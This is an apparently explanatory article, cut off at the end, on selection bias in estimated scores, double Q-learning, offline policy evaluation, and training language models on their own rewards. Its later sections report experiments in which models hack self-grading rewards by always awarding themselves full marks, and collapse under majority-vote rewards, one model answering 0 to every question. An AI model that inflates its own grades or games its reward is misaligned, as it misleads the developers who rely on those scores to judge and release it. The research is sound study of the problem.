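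The more variants a system tests, the more it overestimates the winner. The expected overestimation is 7.7 points with 10 variants, 16.2 with 1,000, and 19.3 with 10,000. A system that proposes and scores variants automatically can easily test thousands.

These figures depend on the shape of the errors. If the errors were spread evenly over a fixed interval, with the same standard deviation of 5 points, the winner of 100 would look only 8.5 points too good, because no error could exceed 8.7. Heavier tails would raise the figure. For any set of 100 errors that average zero and have a root-mean-square size of 5 points, the largest must lie between about 0.5 and 49.7 points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves the lower limit, which holds even if the errors are not independent. The largest error equals the lower limit when 99 variants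 are each overrated by half a point and one is underrated by almost 50, and it equals the upper limit when all the signs are reversed.

It also matters whether the errors in the scores are independent. In self-scores they probably aren't, because one network scores many similar variants. Suppose half of the variance of the errors is common to all 100 variants. The common part shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which variant wins. The remaining part has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and it makes the winner look 8.9 points better than the others when it isn't.

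### Variants that really differ

In practice, some variants are better than others. If their true rewards also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, independent of the errors, the variance of the self-scores is 25 + 25 = 50, so their standard deviation is 7.07 points. The highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations, or 17.7 points, above the mean.

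Differences in quality account for half of the variance in the scores. If the distributions are normal, half of any score's distance from the mean reflects a real difference in quality, on average. The winner is therefore about 8.9 points better than the average variant, and its score is another 8.9 points too high. Selecting by self-score still does better here than choosing at random, which would gain nothing on average, but it misses some of the available gain because the best of the 100 variants is on average 12.5 points above the mean.

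The next table shows the results when only the size of the errors changes. All figures are in points, and the middle two columns show differences from the average variant.

| Standard deviation of errors | Winner's self-score | Winner's true reward | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | +14.0 | +11.2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | +17.7 | +8.9 | 8.9 |
| 10 | +28.0 | +5.6 | 22.4 |

The variant selected using the least accurate estimator is worse than those selected using the others, but it gets the highest score. If the company compared estimators by the scores of the variants they selected, it would choose the least accurate one.

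Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the scores with Bayesian statistics. In the case with equal standard deviations, the engineers would halve each score's distance from the mean. They would then correctly expect the winner to be 8.9 points above average. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so the company would still choose the same version.

Shrinking scores toward the average can improve the choice when some scores are more accurate than others. Suppose one variant scores 20 points above average with an error of standard deviation 10, and another scores 10 points above average with an error of standard deviation 2.5. If true rewards have a standard deviation of 5, the first score shrinks by 80%, to 4 points above average, and the second by 20%, to 8 points, so the second variant is the better choice. But this adjustment requires knowing how much true rewards vary. *Crossvalidation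 and the Disappointed Optimizer* warns that people tend to assume too wide a range, which leaves some of the bias in place.

### Scoring the winner again

Scoring the winner again removes the bias if the second score's errors are independent of the first's. The first errors affect which variant wins, but they don't predict the second error, which still averages zero. Among the 100 equally good variants, the winner's second score averages 60%, so the apparent gain of 12.5 points disappears. When the variants really differ, the second score averages 8.9 points above the mean, which is the winner's true advantage.

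The second score is unbiased but still has some error, with a standard deviation of 5 points if the method is equally accurate. Averaging four independent scores would halve that. The engineers shouldn't include the first score, because it would bias the average.

They must also avoid using the second score to choose a variant. If they rescored the top ten of the equally good variants and kept the one with the highest second score, that score would be about 7.7 points too high. Machine-learning researchers make this mistake when they tune a system on a set of test cases and report its best result on the same set. Van Hasselt describes an artificial problem on which a classifier's true error rate was 50%, but the best result across its settings suggested a rate of 41.7%.

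An unbiased second score of the winner underestimates how good the best variant is, because the winner isn't always the best variant, though this bias is smaller than the first score's upward bias. With real differences between variants, the winner averages 8.9 points above the mean and the best variant 12.5, so the second score is 3.7 points too low on average. Statisticians have proved that for many common distributions, including the normal, no estimator of the best option's value is always unbiased.

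All of this assumes that the second score comes from new measurements or from an estimator that does not share the first one's mistakes.

### Double Q-learning

*Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1989, makes the same kind of choice at every step of training. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it observes a reward r and a new state s′, and moves its estimate towards the target

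r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum selects the best-looking action in the new state and takes that action's estimate at face value, so the target tends to be too high. The algorithm then uses the inflated estimate in the targets for earlier states. Errors can build up a long way. With γ = 0.95, an excess of $1 in every target eventually adds 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = $20 to the estimates.

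A roulette experiment shows how large the effect can get. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt gave Q-learning a choice between 170 ways to bet $1 and walking away, which pays $0. Each bet loses about five cents on average, so walking away is the best choice. After 100,000 rounds of updating every action, one version of Q-learning valued every bet at $22.63 to $22.67. A version with a different learning rate valued them at about $9.60.

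Van Hasselt's solution builds the second, independent score into the algorithm. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, Q_A and Q_B, and uses each new experience to update only one of them, chosen at random. When it updates Q_A, it uses Q_A to select the next action and Q_B to value that action:

a* = the action with the highest Q_A(s′, a′)

target = r + γ Q_B(s′, a*)

When double Q-learning updates Q_A, it chooses an action using Q_A but takes that action's value from Q_B. Updates to Q_B do the reverse. If a lucky run of spins makes an action look good in Q_A, the value used in the update isn't inflated by that luck, because Q_B learned from different spins. On roulette, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than ordinary Q-learning. It can underestimate values, though, because the chosen action may not be the best one. An independent second score of the chosen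 variant falls short of the best variant's value for the same reason.

In 2015 van Hasselt, Guez and Silver looked for the bias in DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network to play Atari video games. They compared its value estimates with the rewards its policies later collected. DQN overestimated values in all 49 games they tested, by varying amounts. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the game scores fell as the overestimates rose sharply.

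To reduce overestimation, Double DQN uses the current network to select an action and an older copy to value it. The median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%. Overestimation is not always harmful, though. DQN played Pong perfectly while overestimating slightly, and adding the same amount to every action's value does not change how the actions rank.

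An older copy of an estimator is a poor substitute for an independent one. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN, which uses an older copy of the network to value the actions the current one picks, still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two estimators, each learning from targets computed with the other's value estimates. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved play in 47.

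In their comparison of designs, more independent estimators overestimated less but also played worse. When the two estimators shared most of their network, overall scores were 31% above Double DQN's. With two entirely separate networks, overestimation fell much further, often turning into underestimation, but the gain in scores was only 23%. In tests on 11 of the games, giving the separate networks separate training data cut overestimation again but substantially harmed play, because each estimator had less to learn from.

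### Optimising into regions without data

The selection effect occurs even if the 100 variants are a random sample and the estimator is equally accurate for each of them. There is a second cause of overestimation when the system uses the estimator to *create* variants, because the search can leave the region covered by the estimator's training data. Harb and colleagues warned about this with gradient ascent. Errors outside that region may be much larger and need not average zero.

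Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver showed that the highest estimate can be too high even without random noise. They took a problem with ten actions, all equally valuable in every state, and fitted a curve to each action's value at a limited number of states. The data points were exact, and the curves differed only because each was fitted to a different set of states. At almost every state, the highest of the ten curves was above the true value. The errors were larger where the data points were further apart. More flexible curves that passed through every data point overestimated more, because they varied more between the points.

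The best-scoring variant also tends to be an unfamiliar one. Suppose 50 of the help desk's variants resemble policies the company has already tried, and the errors in their estimated scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The other 50 are unfamiliar, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. If all 100 are equally good, an unfamiliar variant will get the highest score almost every time, and it will look about 22 points better than it is. An optimiser that follows the estimator's scores will therefore tend to choose the policies that the estimator scores least accurately.

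Scoring the variants again in independent, real trials would reveal one that looks better than it is. A second estimator fitted to the same records might not, because those records contain nothing about how customers respond to that variant.

### The experiment by Paine and colleagues

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) measured these errors on a large collection of trained policies. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns only from recorded behaviour and cannot try anything out. Developers who train many policies this way must use the same records to choose which one to release.

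The study covered ten simulated tasks. Four were standard control problems such as making a two-legged figure walk, and four involved a robot arm handling objects. In the other two, a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom had to run along a corridor or jump over gaps, guided by images from its own camera. The recordings ranged from 100 episodes for the simplest task to 16,000 for each humanoid task.

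For every task the researchers trained 256 policies, varying the size of the network, the learning rate, the length of training and the algorithm.

- Behaviour cloning (BC), with 64 policies, copies the actions in the recordings.
- Critic-regularised regression (CRR), with 128 policies, also copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that its estimator values highly.
- D4PG, with 64 policies, chooses whatever actions its estimator values most, with nothing to keep it near the recordings.

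The estimator here is a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward from a state and an action. Each policy had its own critic, and all three algorithms trained their critics by the same rule. In BC, the critic did not influence the policy. Comparing the algorithms therefore shows what happens as a policy becomes freer to optimise against its critic.

Paine and colleagues scored every policy in two ways. The first score was the average value that the policy's own critic predicted from the starting states, which is a self-score. For the second they used *Fitted Q Evaluation* (FQE), a method that freezes the policy and trains a new critic for it from scratch. FQE goes through the recorded steps and moves Q(s, a) towards

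r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

where π(s′) is the action the frozen policy would take in the new state. This target has no maximum over actions, and the policy can no longer adapt to the critic's errors. But the new critic learned from the same recordings as the old one. Finally, the researchers ran every policy for 100 episodes in the simulator and used the average return as its true reward.

The policies' own critics overestimated nearly every policy, and they did so on all ten tasks. The overestimation was greatest for D4PG, smaller for CRR and smallest for BC. Among the tasks, it was greatest on the humanoid ones, where the critics' scores made D4PG look like the best of the three algorithms when it was the worst.

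The critics were all trained with the same rule, so the order of the algorithms is good evidence that optimising a policy freely against a critic makes the critic's scores less reliable. This optimisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the critics also overrated BC policies, which had not been optimised against them.

Refitting with FQE substantially reduced the overestimation for every algorithm and every group of tasks, and it also improved the rankings. For BC and CRR policies, the rank correlation between FQE score and true reward was above 0.9 on most tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the humanoid tasks, however, FQE still significantly overestimated D4PG policies and ranked them poorly. Its ranking of all 256 policies together was also poor on those tasks because it included the D4PG ones. We would expect this if the D4PG policies took actions that the recordings didn't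 cover, since a new critic trained on the same recordings would have no better information about those actions.

The researchers also tried using the scores only to draw up a shortlist of the five highest-scoring policies. They measured how far the best policy on the shortlist fell below the best policy of all. For BC and CRR, the gap was often close to zero. A company that can run five real trials could therefore get most of the benefit of testing every policy, provided its policies stay near the recorded behaviour.

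### Is Fitted Q Evaluation reliable?

In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2026, first released in 2023), Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues used recordings from the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. They trained 90 policies with conservative Q-learning, a widely used offline algorithm, and scored each with FQE on five different sets of recordings. The scores had little relation to how well the policies played.

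In a further test, the researchers used half of the recordings to train the policies and the other half only to evaluate and select them. Neither FQE nor their own method reliably chose a better policy than random selection did. Separate data keep one estimator's accidental errors from carrying over to another, but both halves came from the same source and could have the same gaps.

Liu and colleagues also proved that selecting the better of two policies is, in general, no easier than evaluating either one. A method that reliably selects the better policy from recordings can also be used to measure a policy's value. The method first compares the policy of interest with an artificial rival that earns a fixed reward of, say, 50. The rival's reward then rises to 75 if the method selects the policy of interest and falls to 25 if it doesn't. Repeating this gives increasingly close estimates of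 the policy's value. Selection therefore has the same known worst case as evaluation, in which the number of recorded episodes required grows exponentially with the length of the task.

The worst case may not be typical, and FQE did well under some conditions in the same study. On two small control problems, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm, the researchers made sure the recordings covered what every candidate policy would do. With about 1,000 episodes, FQE then chose policies close to the best. When it failed in these experiments, it was often because it had greatly overestimated one candidate. This is another example of the optimizer's curse, since one large overestimate is enough to determine which policy is chosen.

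The two studies are compatible if coverage explains their different results. The BC and CRR policies that FQE ranked well had been trained to stay near the recordings, unlike the D4PG policies. Liu and colleagues suggest that poor coverage may also explain the Atari results, because those recordings were not collected with the candidate policies in mind. Neither study varied coverage alone on the harder tasks, so this explanation remains an inference from the easier ones.

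### Choosing between evaluators

FQE has its own settings, such as network size and learning rate, and changing them can change its scores. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because developers who use an evaluator to tune their policies still need a way to tune the evaluator.

Developers can check an ordinary classifier's predictions against the correct labels for held-out data, meaning cases kept out of training. Recorded behaviour has no such labels, because it includes the next state and the immediate reward but not the total reward that a different policy would have gone on to earn. Developers can instead check whether an evaluator's values are consistent from one step to the next, by squaring the difference between Q(s, a) and r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) on held-out steps, but this can favour the wrong evaluator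 when outcomes involve chance.

Suppose every help-desk conversation leads with equal probability to a good state, which always earns 10, or a bad state, which always earns 0, with no discounting. A correct evaluator values the start at 5, the good state at 10 and the bad state at 0. Its difference is 5 in either direction at the first step and zero at the second, so its squared differences total 25 per conversation. A wrong evaluator values the start at 5, the good state at 7.5 and the bad state at 2.5. Its difference is 2.5 in either direction at each step, so its squared differences total 12.5. The correct evaluator scores worse because the test counts unpredictable chance as error.

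Recent methods avoid this by averaging the differences before judging their size, so that good and bad luck cancel. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) compares candidate evaluators in pairs. It multiplies each step's difference by how much the two evaluators disagree about that state and action, then averages the results over the held-out steps. In the example, the correct evaluator's average is zero because its errors of +5 and −5 at the start cancel. The wrong evaluator's total is 6.25 per conversation because its errors occur in exactly the states where the two disagree. The method subtracts a penalty for large disagreements and selects the evaluator whose worst result against any rival is smallest.

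On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this method often chose more accurately than Liu, Zhao and colleagues' earlier tournament, and on a second benchmark the two were about equal. It can only select from the evaluators that developers supply, so if they all overrate a policy, the one it selects will too. The analysis also assumes that the recordings include every kind of situation the new policy would reach. The D4PG policies on the humanoid tasks probably broke that assumption. To evaluate such policies, developers need new recordings or a real trial.

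## What happens when a model is trained on its own scores?

When developers train a model on its own scores, training will tend to raise the score rather than improve the work if raising the score is easier. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing better by the intended standard.

A language model can reward itself in two main ways. It can write a grade for its own answer, which serves as the reward, or it can answer the same question several times and earn a reward for each answer that matches the others. In experiments, both methods have pushed the reward close to its maximum while the model got most questions wrong, although rewarding agreement often improves the model first.

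### When the model writes its own grade

Suppose the help-desk assistant ends each reply with a grade from 0 to 1, and the company uses that grade as the reward. The assistant could get a higher reward by solving more problems and grading itself accurately, but it could also write "1" every time. That would be *wireheading*, or reward hacking by controlling the measurement itself. The name goes back to a 1954 experiment in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of looking for food.

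Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a short proof that awarding oneself full marks beats honest grading. They assume that the model can always award itself 1, whatever the quality of its work, and that an honest step earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. As in Q-learning, each later reward counts for γ times as much as the one before. A model that always awards itself 1 collects

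1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

and no policy can collect more. A model that is honest once and then does as well as possible collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is

1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r,

which is always positive. If r is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, the totals are 10 and at most 9.8. The gap does not depend on γ, so honest grading loses however much or little the future counts.

The proof describes the policy that maximizes this reward, but training may not find it. The answers don't have to be bad, since a model that solves every problem and always writes "1" also earns the maximum. But once every grade is 1, the reward no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones, so it doesn't train the model to give better answers.

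To see what training does in practice, Africa and Ting trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions.

- In *Control*, the reward is an external score, and the model writes no grade.
- In *Honest*, the model grades itself, but the reward ignores the grade and is still the external score.
- In *Selfgrade*, the model's own grade is the reward.

The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

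On summarisation, the reward Llama gave itself quickly rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With external rewards, its accuracy reached about 0.20. The average grade exceeded average accuracy by about 0.92 on summarisation but only about 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that when a model is unlikely to earn a high score honestly, guaranteed full marks become attractive earlier in training.

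Much of the inflation on summarisation did not depend on the reward. In the Honest condition, where high grades brought no reward, the average grade still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55. Both conditions used the same grading prompt, so the remaining inflation of about 0.37 comes from using the grade as the reward. On the other two tasks, where answers are clearly right or wrong, the Honest models were not overconfident on average.

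Some of that 0.55 may come from the way accuracy was measured. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, so a good summary in different words scores low. A model that gave such a summary 0.7 would look overconfident even if a human editor agreed with the grade. The use of ROUGE can't explain the difference between the Honest and Selfgrade conditions, because both used it.

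Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right in the Selfgrade condition while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat solving the task and inflating the grade as two sources of reward that add together. A simpler explanation is that Mistral kept an ability it already had, because correct arithmetic earned nothing extra in that condition.

Africa and Ting tested only two fairly small models on three tasks, and they note that writing a high number is the simplest possible form of tampering. Larger models might resist tampering or do it more subtly. They also warn that even if training ignores the grade, a model that understands its situation could still inflate it, because people use the grades to decide whether to release the model. This experiment could not test for that.

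### Ten samples, six of them wrong

An *agreement reward* replaces the written grade with a comparison of the model's own answers. The model answers a question several times, and an answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. The model can't simply declare an answer good, but it still determines what counts as good because it produces all the answers being compared.

Suppose a customer asks which setting is causing an error, and the assistant produces ten replies. Six name setting A, three name setting B, and one names setting C. The correct answer is B. A *majority reward* gives 1 to every reply that names the most common answer and 0 to the rest. A *frequency reward* gives each reply a score equal to the share of replies that agree with it.

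| Answer | Samples | True reward | Majority reward | Frequency reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B (right) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C (wrong) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measure the *noise* in such rewards as the average distance from the true reward. The majority reward is off by 1 for nine of the ten samples, so its noise is 0.9. The frequency reward's noise is

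(6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.1)/10 = 0.58.

If the six matching replies had been right and the other four wrong, the majority reward would have had no noise, and the frequency reward would have had noise of 0.34. The majority reward is therefore noise-free when the vote is right and very noisy when it is wrong, while the frequency reward is less extreme in both cases.

The lower noise helps less than it seems, because training depends on how rewards compare within the group. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

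| Answer | Using true reward | Using majority reward | Using frequency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | −0.65 | +0.82 | +0.78 |
| B (right) | +1.53 | −1.22 | −0.89 |
| C (wrong) | −0.65 | −1.22 | −2.00 |

Both agreement rewards reinforce the wrong answer and suppress the right one. The frequency reward has about a third less noise, but it reinforces answer A almost as strongly.

The next vote then uses samples from a model that favours the winning answer more strongly. Under the earlier re-weighting rule with β = 1, each round of majority reward multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e. If answer A keeps winning, its share rises from 60% to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds, while the right answer's share falls from 30% to 15%, 6% and 2%. By then, most groups of ten samples contain no right answer, so even an independent evaluator that could recognise it would have none to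 pick.

### Why agreement helps at first

Agreement rewards can still improve a model, because a model's most common answer is often better than its average one. Suppose the help desk trains its assistant on 100 questions. On 60 of them, six samples in ten are right. On the other 40, as in the example above, only three in ten are right and the most common answer is wrong. The assistant's accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each question, its accuracy rises to 60% without any labels.

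The gains stop at 60%. The assistant is now always right on 60 questions and always wrong on 40, and it can't learn which are which by voting on the same questions again.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found large early gains of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, on three collections of problems. At each step the model gave 32 answers to each of 16 problems, and answers that matched the majority earned a reward of 1. The researchers measured accuracy on competition problems kept out of training.

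At its peak, majority-reward training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with each of the three problem collections. With two of them, its peak essentially matched that of training on correct answers. With the third and hardest, DAPO (about 17,400 problems), it reached about 75% of the final performance of training on correct answers.

On the DAPO dataset, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same point, the agreement reward jumped and the model's outputs diverged sharply from the original model's. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. On a second dataset, accuracy collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

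An engineer who watched only the reward would have mistaken the collapse for a breakthrough, because the model can influence its own reward. Testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers would reveal the collapse. In this experiment, holding back 1% of DAPO with its labels was enough to stop training near the peak.

### One answer to every question

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states the collapse as a formal result. If training maximises the majority reward on a question, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1. If that answer is wrong, the model ends up giving it every time, with full reward.

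A penalty for moving away from the original model would limit this, but the penalty is often tiny. Shafayat and colleagues set its weight, β, to 0.001. Under the re-weighting rule, a reward of 1 would then multiply an answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the penalty would impose effectively no limit.

This result applies to one question at a time, so it doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to different questions. In the 100-question example, a model that settled on its most likely answer to each question would keep an accuracy of 60%. If it instead gave the same answer to all of them, it would lose almost all of its accuracy but earn exactly the same reward. The agreement reward depends only on whether answers to the same question match, not on whether they have anything to do with the question.

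Training can reach either outcome because all questions share one set of weights. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of new and difficult problems makes the shortcut easier to learn than the mathematics, and three of their results fit this explanation.

- When they trained on only the 30 problems of a test set, the model settled on one answer per problem, and its accuracy held up. Once all samples agree, every answer gets the same reward and training stops changing the model.
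- When they trained on the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy did not collapse even after three passes through the data. They could pick out the easy problems without labels, by how strongly the original model's samples agreed.
- When they took the majority answers from the original model once and kept them fixed, training was much more stable and about as successful. A model that gives one answer to everything scores badly against fixed answers that differ from question to question.

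Zhang and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observed this behavior in Qwen2.5-3B when it was trained on science questions. The model improved for a while under the majority reward, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was answering 0 to every question.

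The reasoning before those answers was often still good. In one case, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In another, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel with friction and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward of 1 because all the samples agreed. The model had kept at least some of its knowledge of science, but training had taught it not to use that knowledge in its final answer, the only part the reward checked.

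Rahman and colleagues also found that the early gains depend heavily on the model. In their main comparison, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved under the majority reward and stayed stable, on both mathematics and science. It had already been trained on a large amount of extra mathematics. The general-purpose Qwen and Llama models failed, some after improving temporarily. When the researchers rewarded a model for its confidence in each word instead of for agreement, it collapsed in every setting they tried.

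Shafayat and colleagues also used a mathematics model, so their early gains may not carry over to models with weaker preparation. Further training can improve that preparation, however. Rahman and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on worked solutions that included the reasoning. Training with the majority reward then improved the model on problems where it had previously failed.

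Training a model for consistency can affect its behaviour as well as its accuracy, and whether it helps depends on which behaviour becomes consistent. A June 2026 study found that consistency training amplified sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but often reduced reward hacking in the models tested.

### Noise, coupling and skew

To find out which kind of reward error causes the damage, Tan and colleagues measure noise and two other properties.

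*Coupling* is how closely the reward follows the model's own votes. It equals 1 minus the average distance between the reward used in training and the reward that the model's own samples would have produced. An ordinary agreement reward has a coupling of 1. In the ten-sample example, the true reward differs from the majority reward by 0.9 on average, so training on the true reward would have a coupling of 0.1. If the majority were right, the two rewards would be identical, and training on the true reward would also have a coupling of 1. High coupling is therefore harmful only where the model is wrong, and Tan and colleagues measure it separately for right and wrong majorities.

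*Skew* compares two kinds of error. Over-reward gives a wrong answer too much, and under-reward gives a right answer too little. The measure is

skew = (under-reward/over-reward) − (right answers/wrong answers).

If errors were equally common for right and wrong answers, the two ratios would be equal and the skew would be zero. A negative skew means the errors tend towards over-reward.

In the ten-sample example, the majority reward under-rewards three samples and over-rewards six, so the skew is 3/6 − 3/7 = 0.07, close to zero. Across all 100 questions in the earlier example, the 60 where the majority answer is right add no errors but raise the share of right answers to 48%. The skew is then 0.5 − 0.48/0.52, or about −0.42. All of the majority reward's mistakes are on questions where the model does badly, and most of them reward wrong answers.

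To separate the three properties, Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic problems with known answers. They added errors to the true rewards, varying the number of errors, the direction of their bias, and how closely they followed the model's current votes.

More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and beyond some level training collapsed. Errors that followed the model's own votes did substantially more harm than the same amount of error unrelated to those votes. For the same amount of noise, over-reward did more harm than under-reward. Tan and colleagues explain that over-reward pushes the model towards wrong answers, while under-reward weakens the push towards right ones.

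Results from Rahman and colleagues also suggest that the amount of error matters less than its source. The researchers replaced up to 70% of the correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer, chosen before training and kept fixed. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science. When trained instead on majority votes that changed as the model changed, general-purpose Qwen models collapsed on science.

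Tan and colleagues then ran ordinary majority-reward training on the arithmetic problems and used the known answers to correct some of its errors.

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting every under-reward helped about as much as correcting 30% of the over-rewards. This comparison is not entirely fair, because there may be many more over-rewards to correct; in the ten-sample example there are twice as many. The experiment that held the amount of noise constant is better evidence that over-rewards do more harm per error than under-rewards.

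The ten-sample example shows why the two corrections have different effects. Correcting the under-rewards gives 1 to the three right samples, but the six wrong ones keep their 1, so training reinforces both answers equally. Correcting the over-rewards gives all ten samples a reward of 0. No sample then scores above or below the group average, so the question has no effect on the model. With all over-rewards corrected, the model learned only from questions where its majority was right, and it still reached 96%. Most of the damage therefore came from questions where the majority was wrong, and the model would have done better with no reward on those questions.

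A reward that looks better on average can train a worse model. Tan and colleagues compared several kinds of self-reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO. The model's average accuracy on six sets of test problems was 25.7% before training and 38.9% after training with correct answers. Training with the majority reward raised accuracy to 33.0%. The frequency reward is less noisy when the majority is wrong, but it raised accuracy to only 27.1%. Letting the model judge its own answers lowered accuracy to 13.4%.

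On the arithmetic problems, training with the majority reward raised the accuracy of single answers from 41.5% to 57.4%, but the share of problems on which at least one of sixteen samples was right fell from 89.2% to 60.2%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already mostly solve and had stopped producing right answers to many of the others. Scoring with several models instead of one, as Tan and colleagues propose, reduced this drop but did not prevent it.

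All of these experiments use problems with a short answer that a program can check. To use voting on help-desk replies, developers would first have to decide when two replies count as the same answer, and errors in that decision would add to the errors in the vote.

### Can exploration prevent collapse?

A common precaution is to add *exploration*, any training term that keeps the model's answers varied. Developers usually find the right amount by trial and error. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how much is needed in a simplified model of training on a single question.

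Suppose there are n possible answers, and pᵢ is the probability of answer i. With a frequency reward, an answer earns pᵢ on average, and the average reward over all answers is S = p₁² + … + pₙ². Let exploration pull every answer towards an equal share, 1/n, with strength c. Training then changes the score that determines answer i's probability at the rate

pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ).

The first term strengthens answers that are already common, and the second weakens them. Now suppose one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. Setting the rate to zero and dividing out a common factor gives the strength at which the two terms balance:

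c = n M(1 − M)/(n − 1).

With ten possible answers, if c is below 0.1, the model always ends up giving one answer more than 90% of the probability. If c is above 0.278, the formula's maximum, reached at M = 0.5, the model ends up giving all ten answers equally often. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting point. For exploration to prevent collapse, c must exceed 0.178 if the leading answer starts at 20% of the probability, 0.233 if it starts at 30%, and 0.278 once it has half, so collapse is easiest to prevent early in training.

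The majority reward needs much stronger exploration than the frequency reward. For ten answers and groups of 16 samples, Hwang and Hwang calculate boundaries of 0.363 and 0.766 for the majority reward, compared with 0.0875 and 0.243 for the frequency reward. An exploration setting that prevents collapse under the frequency reward may therefore have no effect under the majority reward.

One popular method of exploration adds a bonus for rare answers, and its effect depends on when the program adds it. If the program adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the bonus prevents collapse when its weight exceeds 1/log(G − 1) for groups of G samples, which is about 0.37 for G = 16. If the program adds it after the division, the weight must be two to three times larger, so the same weight can prevent collapse in one program but not in another. Sampling more randomly, another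 common precaution, changes how fast the model collapses but not whether it does.

Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration cannot correct a wrong majority if it treats all answers alike, because it never changes which answers are more likely than others. In the ten-sample example, enough exploration would keep answer B among the samples, but answer A would never become less likely than B. In the simplified model above, the only alternative to collapse is for all answers to become equally likely, which discards any information the model had about which was best.

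Their experiment with a real language model shows a milder version of this trade-off. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the majority reward on 500 mathematics problems and added a bonus for rare answers before the division. The bonus prevented collapse, and the model more often had at least one right answer among 32 samples. But a single answer was less likely to be right than one from a model trained without the bonus.

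The calculations also treat each question separately, so they don't cover a model that learns to answer 0 to everything. Exploration would probably make that harder to learn, because it makes the model vary its answers. But something other than the vote would still have to pick out the right answer.

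## Do models favour their own work?

Voting can't pick out the right answer when most samples are wrong, so developers often have a language model, called a *judge*, grade the answers. A judge that wrote some of the answers itself may rate them higher than their quality warrants, a tendency called *self-preference bias*.

A judge can give its own work high marks without having this bias. Its work may be better, it may mark all work leniently, or its random errors may have happened to favour its own work. Suppose the help-desk assistant and a rival model answer the same questions, and two judges mark the replies out of 10.

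| Judge | Assistant's replies | Rival's replies |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| An outside model | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The assistant puts its own replies a full point ahead. The outside model agrees that they are better, but only by half a point. The remaining half point,

(8.0 − 7.0) − (7.0 − 6.5) = 0.5,

is the estimate of self-preference bias. Leniency drops out because it raises both of the assistant's marks equally, and averaging over many replies removes most of the random error. But the estimate depends on the outside model. If the assistant's replies really are a full point better, the assistant is right and the outside model has undervalued them.

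### How researchers measure it

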